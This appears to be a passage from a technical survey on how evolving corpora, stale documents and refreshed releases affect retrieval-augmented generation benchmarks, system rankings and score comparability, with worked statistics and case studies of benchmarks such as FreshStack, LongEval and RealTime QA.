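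The clean and damaged documents are all in one index, with labels that let the researchers restrict a search to one kind and severity of damage while keeping everything else the same. They tested five models on 700 questions under 15 conditions: no documents, clean documents, all documents together, and documents with each of the 12 kinds of damage. The results in the table are averages over the three levels of severity.

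| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Wrong answer substituted | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradictory claim added | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Errors in numbers | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
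| Filler text | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| All versions together | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |

Every model scored lower with a wrong answer substituted into the documents than with no documents at all. A higher score without documents did not guarantee more resistance to wrong answers. Qwen scored 4.5 points above Opus without documents but 45 points below it when the documents gave a wrong answer.

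The "filler" documents in Yang and colleagues' test must usually have still contained the answer. Llama scored 94.0% with them but only 42.3% from memory, which is all it could have relied on if it had discarded them as irrelevant. The result therefore doesn't support their conclusion that models easily discard irrelevant text.

Severity mattered less than expected. Substituted answers did about the same harm at every severity level, and contradictions were often most harmful at the middle level. No human readers checked the levels, so this pattern may come from how Claude 3 Haiku followed its instructions.

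Only the last row resembles a collection in which good and bad versions coexist. About 79% of the retrieved passages there were damaged, but that figure overstates the harm because half of the damaged versions had only number errors or filler and mostly kept the right answer. The substituted-answer row is closer to a search that returns only the shop's old policy.

### Natural change and controlled damage

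Benchmarks built from natural change use realistic documents and questions, but several things change at once, so the cause of a failure can be hard to identify. In *ChronoPlay*, new questions lowered recall even when the game stayed the same. On the live web, TREKBench-Wild needed reruns with selected pages to distinguish poor search from poor choice of evidence.

RAGStress avoids this problem by asking the same questions under every condition, so the documents must have caused the differences. But the damage it does to documents doesn't closely resemble ageing. An old policy was once correct, usually has a date and may have a successor in the same collection, all of which can help a system reject it. On the other hand, the answers to MMLU questions rarely change, so a model's memory tends to support the right one. If the shop changed its policy after a model's training ended, the model's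 memory and the old document would both support the same wrong answer. RAGStress could therefore overstate or understate the harm from outdated documents.

In *RARE*, Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) generated 48,322 questions from about 400 time-sensitive documents on finance, economics and policy. They then altered the documents by deleting the answer or by translating the text into another language and back. RAG systems had more trouble with altered documents than with altered questions. This method combines realistic material with controlled changes, but deleting the answer from a report does not recreate an earlier edition of it.

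Real pairs of old and new documents avoid that weakness, and a tester can still control which ones the model receives. The shop could ask the same questions with only the new policy, with both policies, and with both plus a note that the old one has expired. The drop in score from the first condition to the second would measure preference failure, and the third would show how much of that drop the note reverses. The shop could use search logs to measure separately how often the retriever finds the new policy.

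## Do system rankings change when the corpus is updated?

Updating the corpus can change every system's score without changing their order. Suppose retriever A leads retriever B by g points, and an update changes their scores by a and b points. A's new lead is g + a − b, so B overtakes A only if b − a is greater than g. If both retrievers lose ten points, the old scores overstate their current performance, but a developer who used those scores to choose A still has the better retriever.

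Something similar happens when different people judge the same documents. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025), new annotations generally lowered the systems' scores but changed their ranking less. The outliers were systems based on language models or distilled from them (trained to imitate a larger model).

### Counting the pairs that swap

Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two rankings agree by comparing every pair of systems. With n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If D of these pairs swap places between the two rankings, and there are no ties, then

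τ = 1 − 4D / (n(n − 1))

Kendall's tau (τ) is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The share of system pairs that swap order is (1 − τ)/2, so a tau of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs swap. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) reports that Voorhees considers two rankings functionally equivalent at a tau of 0.9 or above. The study replaced the relevance judgements in two collections with automatic ones and found taus from 0.90 to 0.93, so changing the judge alone can swap up to 5% of pairs.

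Kendall's tau gives every swap in the ranking the same weight, whether it involves the two best systems or the two worst, and whether the scores reverse by 0.1 points or 10.

### FreshStack after a year

*FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is a retrieval benchmark built from programmers' questions on Stack Overflow about five recent software topics. Its corpus consists of code and documentation from GitHub. GPT-4o splits each accepted answer into nuggets, the separate facts that a good answer needs. Several retrievers then collect candidate documents by searching with the accepted answer and with versions of the question, and GPT-4o labels which nuggets each document supports.

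Kuissi, Subrahmanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Still Fresh?*, tested how well this benchmark works after its corpus changes. They kept its 203 questions about LangChain, a toolkit for building applications with language models, along with the original nuggets, and rebuilt the corpus from ten GitHub repositories as they stood in October 2024 and October 2025. They then collected new candidate documents from each snapshot and had another model, Cohere's Command A, judge them. A document counted as relevant if it supported at least one nugget.

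Old judgements could hardly have been reused, because the benchmark identifies each document, a passage of up to 2,048 tokens, by its file path and its position in the file. Moving a file, or adding a line near its top, breaks the link between a judgement and its passage.

The corpus changed a lot during the year:

| Repository | Documents, 2024 | Documents, 2025 | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 |
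|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 11,037 | 3,628 | 2,000 (50.9%) | 921 (24.8%) |
| LangChain.js | 3,852 | 3,921 | 733 (18.6%) | 950 (25.5%) |
| LlamaIndex | 11,627 | 9,751 | 634 (16.1%) | 842 (22.6%) |
| Transformers | 13,580 | 13,798 | 173 (4.4%) | 223 (6.0%) |
| Chroma | 1,359 | 2,949 | 127 (3.2%) | 245 (6.6%) |
| All ten | 43,558 | 39,165 | 3,931 | 3,719 |

LangChain's repository lost two thirds of its documents, and its share of the relevant documents fell by half. The 2025 corpus still supported 639 of the 640 nuggets, so all but one question kept full support. A question about an error when loading PDF files had 12 relevant documents in 2024, 11 of them from LangChain. In 2025 it had 26 from six repositories, and the competing toolkit LlamaIndex supplied the most.

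Kuissi and colleagues attribute this shift to material moving from LangChain to other projects, and they show one piece of code that did so. But part of the shift may come from how they collected candidates. Each search method passed only its top 50 documents to the judge, so when LangChain's pages disappeared, other pages moved up into the top 50. The Transformers repository grew by less than 2%, while its number of relevant documents rose by 29%. Some of those documents may have been just as useful in 2024 but ranked too low to be judged.

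### One swap, seven swaps or fourteen

Kuissi and colleagues ran 14 retrievers on both snapshots, which gives 91 pairs. They used FreshStack's three measures, which Thakur and colleagues define as follows:

| Measure | What it rewards | Tau | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@50 | Finding a large share of the relevant documents in the top 50 | 0.978 | 1 |
| α-nDCG@10 | Placing relevant documents near the top of the first ten, without repeating the same facts | 0.846 | 7 |
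| Coverage@20 | Supporting as many different nuggets as possible with the top 20 | 0.692 | 14 |

Only Recall@50 meets the 0.9 rule, which allows at most four pairs of the 14 systems to swap order. Only one pair swapped on Recall@50, and those two systems were 1.2 points apart in 2024 and 0.1 points apart in 2025.

The average α-nDCG@10 score fell from 40.8 to 38.6 on a scale of 100. BM25 fell from 22.8 to 18.7, but it was already far behind in last place and stayed there. A smaller loss changed the ranking in the middle of the table. The smallest Qwen3 model led Jina v4 by 3.4 points in 2024, then lost 3.1 while Jina gained 0.9, leaving Qwen3 0.6 points behind.

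Coverage@20 looks the least reliable, and Kuissi and colleagues suggest that the retrievers struggle to find passages varied enough to cover every nugget. Another, simpler reason may be that five retrievers were within 1.3 points of one another in 2024, so small changes could reorder them. Eleven of the 14 swapped pairs had been less than two points apart. A few moves were larger, such as BGE's rise from ninth place to fourth or fifth. But the two larger Qwen3 models held the top two places on every measure in both years, so a developer choosing between the leaders would have done almost as well using the older corpus.

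### Why this test favours stability

FreshStack selects questions that are likely to still have supporting documents after the corpus is updated. Thakur and colleagues removed every question with a nugget that no document supported, which cut the set by about a third on average. The remaining LangChain questions had an average of 10.9 relevant documents each under the original judgements, so losing a few pages is unlikely to leave such a question without support.

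Both rankings also use the same judge, Command A, and the same method of collecting candidate documents. If Command A is biased towards a certain style of document, it favours the same retrievers in both years. Four of the 14 retrievers were also used to choose the candidates, and unjudged documents count as irrelevant. Such biases can make the rankings agree more than they would with independent judgements. Kuissi and colleagues report no human check of Command A's decisions.

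An old answer can be bad advice even if the updated corpus still supports its nuggets. LangChain has moved its code for agents to a separate project, LangGraph, which is not among the ten repositories. A page in those repositories could still support the 2024 answer to a question about agents, but a programmer asking today would need the LangGraph documentation. Kuissi and colleagues warn that collections such as Wikipedia, where the answers change, may need new nuggets for each snapshot.

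The study also evaluates only retrieval, not the final answers. In FreshStack's tests across all five topics, GPT-4.1's answers fully covered 60.0% of the nuggets without documents and 63.3% with retrieved ones. When retrieval makes so little difference, the ranking of retrievers could remain stable while the ranking of complete RAG systems depended mostly on their generators. The study is also limited to LangChain, a technical topic where competing projects document the same tasks. A company that deletes its only page on a subject has no other documents to fall back on.

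### Three collections with less stable rankings

Keller, Breuer and Schaer (2024), in *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections*, reached a less reassuring conclusion. They ran five unchanged systems on three collections and kept the questions the same from one date to the next:

- **TripClick** contains medical papers. They divided it by publication date to simulate a library that only grows, from about 566,000 papers to 1.5 million over many years.
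- **TREC-COVID** comes from the first phase of the pandemic. Over five rounds of judging, it grew from about 51,000 papers to 191,000.
- **LongEval** contains web pages from three separate months. By the last month, it had lost more than half a million of its 1.6 million pages.

The rankings appeared unstable on TripClick, LongEval and TREC-COVID. Two systems that used language models, one to rerank results and one to add likely questions to each document, tended to do best on TripClick and LongEval, but a combination of three older word-matching methods overtook them in the later rounds of TREC-COVID.

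These results are hard to compare with those from FreshStack. Keller and colleagues don't report tau between the system rankings, and five systems form only ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent systems would lower tau from 1 to 0.8. On LongEval and TREC-COVID, only some of the later scores differed significantly from BM25's first score, which suggests chance could explain some of the changes in order.

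To test what happens without new judgements, they also searched each later corpus and scored the results with the original ones. On TREC-COVID, a question's old and new precision in the top ten (the share of those results that are relevant, from 0 to 1) typically differed by 0.16 to 0.25 after one round and by 0.36 to 0.49 after four. Systems were finding new papers that the old judgements didn't cover, and the scoring treated those papers as irrelevant.

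The measure bpref reduces this problem by ignoring unjudged documents and checking only whether known relevant documents rank above known irrelevant ones. Its typical difference after four rounds was about 0.15. In 2006, Ian Soboroff argued that such measures make it possible to evaluate search on the changing web using a static test collection, with little or no extra judging. Keller and colleagues found bpref steadier in most cases, but not steady enough to support that claim without restrictions. On the LongEval pages, bpref changed more than precision did, perhaps because there were only about three judgements per question, so precision could not change much.

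The size of the corpus can affect system rankings even when none of its documents are out of date. *GenTREC* (2025) reports an experiment that drew 100 random samples from a standard TREC collection, each about 5.5 times smaller than the original, and ranked the same systems on each. The average tau between rankings on the full and reduced collections was 0.91 for precision in the top 100 and 0.78 for mean average precision, which considers the whole ranking, but only 0.23 for precision in the top ten. Rankings on a benchmark whose corpus keeps growing could therefore change much more on some measures than on others.

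### LongEval: new documents and new queries

The LongEval pages come from a campaign of the same name at CLEF, a European forum for testing search systems. Unlike the other studies, LongEval changes the queries as well as the documents. Participants develop a system on earlier data, then run it on later snapshots without retraining. The relevance judgements come from a statistical model of users' clicks.

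Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, compared rankings on two kinds of search:

| Search | Snapshots compared | Tau | Approximate share of pairs swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web (the French search engine Qwant) | March and May 2023 | 0.930 | 3.5% |
| Web | March and August 2023 | 0.893 | 5% |
| Scientific papers (the CORE library) | November–December 2024 and January 2025 | 0.500 | 25% |

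On web search, the rankings were almost stable enough over five months to meet the 0.9 rule. On scientific papers, a quarter of the pairs of systems swapped order within a few weeks. Three versions of BM25 that searched full texts scored about 0.10 in the first period, when the leading systems scored 0.16. In January, these three versions ranked highest, with scores of 0.29. Adjusting the scores for the difficulty of each query raised Kendall's tau only to 0.587.

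The number of queries may explain this contrast. The web test had 63,416 queries across its snapshots, while the first scientific snapshot had only 99 test queries, so a few unusual ones could move a system several places. The time between snapshots can't explain the contrast, since the less stable pair was closer together. The 492 queries for January were new, and the documents and clicks changed too, so the experiment can't separate these causes.

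The fourth edition, in 2026, focuses on scholarly search, according to CLEF's *LongEval* page, and LongEval lists RAG as one of its four tasks. For its ordinary retrieval task, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, give official scores for two baselines and their own systems. The table shows nDCG@10 in 2025:

| System | March–May | June–August | September–November |
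|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 on full texts, adjusted for publication dates | 0.285 | 0.267 | 0.180 |
| BM25 on full texts | 0.275 | 0.239 | 0.153 |
| BM25 on titles and abstracts | 0.270 | 0.236 | 0.140 |
| Qwen3 vectors on titles and abstracts | 0.228 | 0.189 | 0.125 |

The ordinary BM25 baseline lost almost half its score in six months, but the ranking of the four systems never changed. The comparison is small, and three of the four systems are variants of BM25, so they are likely to succeed and fail on many of the same queries.

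### Which changes disturb the order?

Moved documents had little effect on system rankings in the FreshStack test, where most of the swaps were between systems with close scores. That result depends on judging the documents again, since the old judgements would miss the moved pages.

New queries do not necessarily change the rankings either. The web test had new queries each month, but it had thousands of them from the same search engine. A new release with 100 questions gives a much less certain ranking, even if its questions come from the same source. If the mix of topics also changes, a different system may actually be best for the new questions.

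None of these retrieval studies isolates the separate risk that the correct answers change. Re-judging documents against an old answer key can raise a retriever's score for finding obsolete pages. Outdated answers can also favour some models over others, as on BoolQ.

The loss of remembered answers also affects systems unequally. A similar problem appears in LongEval's web results, where some systems used old clicks. One baseline promoted documents that had been relevant to the same query in earlier months. Its score fell by 29% between March and August, while plain BM25 lost 10%. The leading system in March, from team RACOON, also used earlier judgements and lost 33%. By August it was third, behind that baseline and a system from team RISE, and the March order of these three had reversed. Tau was still 0.893 because most of the other pairs kept their order.

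Their August scores were only 1.3 points apart, and adjusting for query difficulty put the baseline first and RACOON second, so the new order is uncertain. RISE also lost 22%, so stale clicks are probably only part of the explanation. The ranking change on *LiveBrowseComp* is similarly weak evidence because it came mostly from one model.

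## Can scores be compared when the test or the web has changed?

Suppose a RAG system scores 60% on a benchmark's May release, and the system's successor scores 56% on the June release. The new system may be worse, but the June questions may also be harder, the corpus may have lost useful pages, or the search engine may rank pages differently. This ambiguity is the main objection to refreshed benchmarks. A static benchmark with a stored corpus avoids it because only the system changes.

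Chance is another possible cause. If each release has 300 questions, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40/300 + 0.56 × 0.44/300) ≈ 4.0 points

If two systems were equally good and the releases equally hard, the score would therefore fall by 4 points or more about one time in six. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 12 points to a gain of 4. Using 1,200 questions per release would only halve the standard error, and adding questions does not correct for a change in difficulty.

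In their survey of contamination, Chen and colleagues found no standard criteria for judging benchmarks that change, so maintainers have to choose among several partial fixes.

### Running both systems on both releases

The most direct way to make scores comparable is to run the old system again on the new release, as SMART's developers did at TREC. The results below are invented.

| | May release | June release |
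|---|---|---|
| Old system | 60% | 52% |
| New system | 63% | 56% |

The new system is ahead on both releases, and the June questions are harder for both systems. Testing both systems on the same questions also makes the comparison less noisy. If the two systems agree on 85% of questions, as ImageNet models do, the standard error of the difference between them within a release is about 2.2 points instead of 4.0. Averaged over both releases, the new system leads by 3.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.6.

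This fix requires a working copy of the old system. Anyone can store an open model's weights, but companies retire commercial models, and a research product can change its model or search engine without changing its name. Comparisons in the May column also become less fair over time, because newer models could already have learned the answers.

If nobody can run the old system, it is safest to compare only systems tested on the same release. DRAGOn's version numbers and OKBench's signatures make it easy to check that the releases match. Systems that search the live web also have to run at about the same time. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) recommends a short testing window so that all the compared agents search nearly the same web. This allows a fair ranking at one point in time but doesn't measure progress since an earlier test.

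Rankings from different test periods can agree. *EverydayBench* reran three agents 30 days apart and judged each set of outputs promptly. The agents' average scores stayed in the same order, and 299 of 342 task-level comparisons between agents (87%) had the same result. Scores for stored outputs fell as web pages changed, but scores for the fresh runs showed no systematic decline. However, the gaps between the agents were large compared with the changes from run to run, so the test doesn't show that agents with close scores would keep their order.

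### Linking releases without the old system

A maintainer can try to make each release equally hard for people. Question writers for *LiveBrowseComp* first had to attempt ten BrowseComp questions and solve at least two, which taught them the intended difficulty. People's solve rates on the two sets were close (30% and 31%), but such checks are slow and imprecise. If solvers attempted 100 questions from each set at those rates, the difference would have a standard error of 6.5 points, and the failed attempts alone would take almost 280 hours at two hours each. People also won't notice a change that affects only machines, such as a website that starts to block automated readers.

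Exam boards often link tests by repeating some questions, and benchmark designers can do the same. Suppose 100 of June's 300 questions also appeared in May. The old system's results on them are already stored, so this method works even if the model has been retired. If the new system does better on those 100, it is probably better overall, however hard the other 200 are. Repeating questions removes the bias from a change in difficulty, but most of the noise remains. With 85% agreement, the standard error on 100 questions is 3.9 points, almost as large as in the original comparison.

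Shared questions also bring back the risk of leakage. By June, May's questions may be on the web or in a model's training data. If this raises the new system's score on the shared questions by five points, anyone using those questions to link the two tests will mistake all five points for an improvement in the system. Keeping the questions private delays the problem, but every test of a commercial model sends them to the company that runs it.

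A statistical model can combine results from many systems and releases. The simplest is the Rasch model, which gives each system an ability θ and each question a difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The model can link two releases only if at least one system or question appears in both. Otherwise, adding the same number to every June ability and difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. In the invented example, the old system appears in both releases. If all questions within a release are equally hard, its fall from 60% to 52% means that the difficulty b rose by about 0.33. The new system's 56% in June then corresponds to about 64% in May.

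The weak point is assuming that a question is equally difficult for every system once general ability is accounted for. A question about an event in March 2026 may be easy for a model trained that summer and hard for one trained a year earlier. Treating memory and search as separate abilities would be more realistic, but estimating them takes more data, including closed-book results.

### Storing the search results

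Comparisons are simpler if the documents stay the same. *CRAG* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) stores search results along with its 4,409 questions. Each question comes with up to 50 pages from the Brave search engine and a record of when it was asked. *CRAG* also provides 38 simulated interfaces to a stored database of 2.6 million people, companies and other things. One interface returns a company's past share prices, so a question about Costco's share price "today" can keep its original answer for years.

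CRAG has three tasks, which supply five pages, five pages plus the database, and 50 pages plus the database. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy rose from 33.5% without documents to 35.9%, 41.3% and 43.6% on the three tasks. All systems get the same material, so the benchmark tests how well they select and read evidence, but not the original search. Yang and colleagues estimate that even the 50 pages lack the necessary fact for 15% of the questions.

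They also tested commercial assistants, which used their own search. Microsoft's Copilot Pro answered 62.6% of the questions perfectly, but this is not directly comparable with GPT-4 Turbo's 43.6%. The assistants had access to different documents, and people graded their answers, while language models graded GPT-4 Turbo's.

### Separating the retriever from the model

An agent that writes its own queries needs a corpus to search. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides one for BrowseComp, which was released with questions and answers but no supporting pages. The researchers gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3, which looked for pages supporting each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking the evidence and adding missing pages. To collect misleading pages, the researchers used GPT-4o to split each question into about seven simpler searches,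 then saved pages from the Google results.

The BrowseComp-Plus corpus has 100,195 documents and supports 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. The other 436 were dropped because o3 returned no usable evidence (124), a program couldn't download a page (137) or the question failed the human check (175). Since these losses were not random, a score on BrowseComp-Plus is not comparable with one on BrowseComp.

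Within the new benchmark, though, a researcher can change the model and the retriever separately:

| Model | Accuracy with BM25 | Accuracy with Qwen3 vectors (8B) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.7% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |

Replacing BM25 with the better retriever, Qwen3, raised GPT-5's score by 14 points and GPT-4.1's by 21. When GPT-4.1 was given all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% correctly, so its low scores came mainly from failing to find the evidence. The retriever also changed the ranking of the models, which a live test using one search engine would not have shown. Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 with BM25 but behind both with Qwen3.

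Even with a fixed corpus, other settings affect scores. The agents normally saw only the first 512 tokens of each document. Letting GPT-4.1 open whole documents raised its score with Qwen3 from 35.4% to 43.6%.

Corpus size matters too. Chen and colleagues added millions of educational web pages to the corpus, making it about 98 times as large by their own figures, although they describe it as roughly 10 times. With the model Qwen3-32B, the Qwen3 retriever's lead over BM25 shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The order of the retrievers stayed the same, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the small corpus supports the same findings. But most of the lead disappeared, and they tried the larger corpus with only two agents, both weak.

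### A stored web in place of a commercial search engine

*DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) offers researchers a free search engine for stored web pages. One collection has about 87 million English pages from 2022, and another has more than 180 million from a crawl in late 2024. A separate function returns the stored text of a page, so a grader can check a citation even if the live page has changed.

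Five systems answered 1,000 questions drawn from Bing searches, first with each system's usual commercial search and then with the 2022 pages. The scores are the percentage of key points that the answers covered.

| System | Commercial search | Stored pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| HuggingFace-DeepSearch | 33.0 | 35.2 |
| OpenDeepSearch | 32.9 | 42.8 |
| Search-o1 | 28.9 | 29.9 |
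| Search-R1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

Only one pair changed places, and those two systems had been less than 0.1 points apart. But OpenDeepSearch gained almost 10 points without any change to the system, so scores from the two kinds of search can't go on one leaderboard. The higher scores also don't prove that the stored search engine is better, because the key points came from pages that Bing users had clicked on, and the questions and the stored pages come from the same 2022 web collection.

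*Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) also found that, on 89 research tasks, agents searching frozen pages performed comparably to agents on the live web. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports results from the same frozen-page system, which keeps conditions consistent over time.

The main drawback of testing on stored pages is that outsiders can't replace the search engine inside a commercial product, so the products many people use are the hardest to test under controlled conditions. Ning and colleagues give no stored-page scores for the products they tested from Perplexity and OpenAI. *A guide for LLM assisted web research* describes a single run of 11 commercial tools on the Deep Research Bench tasks, but the continuously updated leaderboard uses stored pages and leaves such tools out.

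### What can be repeated on the live web?

Live tests cover difficulties that a stored corpus removes, such as blocked pages, dead links and information published that morning. *LiveResearchBench* has 100 tasks from daily life, business and academia that require real-time search, and it took people more than 1,500 hours to build. Such tests are hard to reproduce because pages and answers change and because, as *TimeWarp* (2026) points out, websites use anti-bot measures.

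Search services add their own variation. *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) compared the pages that different AI search engines cited and found that, in the complete subset of its data, their top five citations had no web address in common. The results for 4 and 5 June were identical, so testing on two days does not guarantee two independent measurements. The paper recommends reporting dates, location, search settings and any caching. *VistaHop* (2026) records each query and its ranked results with a timestamp, because its search provider doesn't offer a fixed version of the ranking.

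Such records are more useful for repeating some parts of an evaluation than others. *LongSearchEval* (2026) distinguishes three cases. Anyone can recalculate its scores offline from 1,600 stored runs. Rerunning the LLM judges may give different verdicts, because providers update their models. Revisiting the cited pages produces new evidence, since the pages may have changed or disappeared.

*SciHazard* (2026), a safety benchmark whose grading relies on web search, stores every search response under its query, settings and date limit. When the grader repeats a search, it gets the stored response, so outsiders can reproduce the published scores. A new model's answers, however, may lead to searches with no stored response, which have to use the live web. Search logs are therefore enough to check the original score, but testing a new system under the same conditions requires a stored corpus and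 a working search engine.

### How a stored corpus ages

A stored corpus keeps search conditions constant, but newer models learn more of its contents. *CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on questions from four older benchmarks, using a fixed corpus of 553 million documents assembled to train language models. The table shows results for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Source of questions | Questions | Closed-book | With search |
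|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 204 | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| Total Recall QA | 68 | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| DeepSearchQA | 71 | 70.4% | 90.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 80 | 52.5% | 85.0% |

The model's closed-book score on the HotpotQA questions was near 90%, so retrieval could raise that score only a little. The model may be less familiar with the full HotpotQA set, because CMASS keeps only questions that its training corpus can support, and those questions are more likely to rely on well-known facts. Retrieval could raise the score more on BrowseComp-Plus, but the model still answered more than half of those questions from memory.

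Moving old questions to a new corpus changes the test. CMASS includes only 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions, and the researchers changed 43 of those so that the new documents would support a single answer. They publish a dated list of changes, which readers can use to identify the version a score belongs to, but the list doesn't make scores from different versions comparable.

Stored pages also become less representative of what people search for. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that their collections can't cover emerging topics well.

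### Archiving each release

A compromise is to freeze each release, archive it and replace it on a schedule. The archive should contain the questions, reference answers, corpus, search index and grading instructions, along with every system's answer to each question. The third edition of FutureSearch's forecasting benchmark, Bench to the Future, has 2,386 questions with known outcomes and a frozen web corpus. Its current leaderboard covers tests from June to August 2026. *LiveBrowseComp* also archives its releases, but its main tests used a live search service, so storing the questions is not enough to recreate the original conditions.

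When a new release replaces an old one, the maintainer can run every available system on both, which produces a table like the one for May and June. Errors accumulate when many releases are linked this way. Suppose each month's new system is compared only with the previous month's, with a standard error of 2.2 points. After 12 comparisons, the standard error of the difference between the first and last systems' scores is about 7.6 points.

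The maintainer could reduce this problem by storing an open model and its retriever as a permanent reference and running them on every release. The first and last systems would then each need only one comparison with the reference, and the standard error of the estimated difference between them would be about 3.1 points. This assumes that a given lead over the reference means the same thing on every release, which becomes less certain as the questions change.

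## What does it take to keep a benchmark current?

Every release of a refreshed benchmark needs someone to collect documents, write or revise questions, and check the answers. Many projects have promised to do this every week or month, and several appear to have stopped.

### One release from start to finish

Maintainers first need documents they may lawfully copy. *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) took quiz questions from news sites and cited fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Li and colleagues assume that fair use also covers the news articles they distribute with OKBench, and leave it to users to comply with local law. Using Wikipedia and Wikidata avoids most of this trouble because their licences allow copying.

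The maintainers then need to know what has changed since the last release. They can compute a hash of each page, a short code that changes whenever the text does. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) hashes only a page's main text, so that a new menu or advert doesn't count as a change. Of the pages it followed, 477 had changed after an hour, 699 after a day and 1,195 after a week. But a new hash doesn't necessarily mean that an answer has changed. For DailyQA, Cheng and Dou compare only infoboxes, the fact tables at the side of Wikipedia articles, where each answer has its own field.

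The next step is to write new questions or revise old answers. DailyQA's software drafts about 11,000 questions per update, of which about 8,000 pass its automatic checks. The software then limits the number in each subject area, leaving about 3,000 a week. One check drops a question unless the search engine DuckDuckGo returns the right Wikipedia page in its top ten results, so the set favours questions that are easy to search for.

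Updating a DailyQA answer only requires reading the same infobox field in a later version of the page. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) extends this idea to other websites by storing a small program with each question. The program turns a word like "tomorrow" into a date, opens the site and reads the current answer. A change in the site's layout can break the program or make it return the wrong number.

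A person should then check a random sample. Even if all 100 questions in a sample are sound, up to about 3% of the release could still be faulty (at 95% confidence), or about 60 questions in a release of 2,000.

Once a release is ready, the maintainers store it and stop editing it. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, records the exact versions of its tasks, websites, code and system images in a file called a manifest. Each correction produces a new manifest and leaves the old one unchanged. *LiveSearchBench* logs a hash and a timestamp for each Wikidata snapshot so anyone can trace a question to its data.

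Some maintainers also hide the newest questions or, as DRAGOn's do, the answers. According to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), frequent refreshing lets maintainers publish older test sets for outsiders to inspect.

Before publishing results, the maintainers run a few familiar systems on the new release. If all of them do much worse than before, the new questions may be faulty or harder. Published scores need a release number and a note on which other releases they are comparable with. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of language models on Australian clinical policy, had six releases between July and October 2026. Two only added models, which kept earlier scores comparable, but two others changed how some questions were scored, so earlier scores were no longer comparable. Maintainers can retire a release by closing it to new entries and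 keeping its files available.

### RealTime QA: thirty questions every Saturday

Every Saturday at 3 am GMT, Kasai and colleagues posted about 30 multiple-choice questions from the weekly quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. They left out quizzes from the New York Times and ABC Australia because of a paywall or trouble extracting the questions automatically. They ran each question through a Google search of the three sites and shared the top ten articles. Participants had until the next Saturday to submit answers.

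The researchers ran six baseline systems each week. The table shows results for three of them, all using OpenAI's GPT-3, on the 1,470 questions from June 2022 to June 2023.

| Documents given to GPT-3 | Multiple choice | Free text, exact match |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 15.3% |
| Wikipedia from December 2018 | 43.9% | 13.3% |
| Current news articles | 66.5% | 34.6% |

Old documents were no better than none, while current articles added about 20 points. The researchers read the free-text answers from the first six weeks and judged 52% correct, 34% wrong because of retrieval errors, and 13% wrong because of reading errors. Automatic exact matching had accepted only 28.7% of the answers from those weeks, so it missed almost half of the correct ones.

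The researchers scored 96.7% themselves on 300 of the questions, using Google. They decided not to repeat this regularly, to keep the project sustainable.

The RealTime QA dataset ends on 12 January 2024, according to *NeoQA* (2025), which recovered 660 later questions from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Those questions came from the same three news sites and ran to September 2024, so quizzes were still available after the dataset ended. Copies of the RealTime QA code repository from November 2024 and August 2025 both show 78 recorded changes, and both still include the promise of weekly questions.

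The loss of a baseline model may have contributed to the end of RealTime QA's updates. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002, which the GPT-3 baselines used, on 4 January 2024, about a week before the last questions, though the timing may be a coincidence. Stanford AIMS preserves the systems' answers on its *RealTime QA* page but found no licence for the dataset, so the terms for reusing it are unclear.

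### FreshQA: the same questions with new answers

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, recruited researchers and freelancers to write the 600 FreshQA questions and paid the freelancers $2 each. The questions fall into four equal groups. The answers in one group almost never change, those in another change over several years, and those in a third change within a year. The fourth group has false premises, such as a question about the round in which Novak Djokovic lost at the 2022 Australian Open. (He was not allowed to play.)

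Early on, Vu and colleagues made the set easier to maintain by excluding questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week and giving each remaining question an expected date for its next review.

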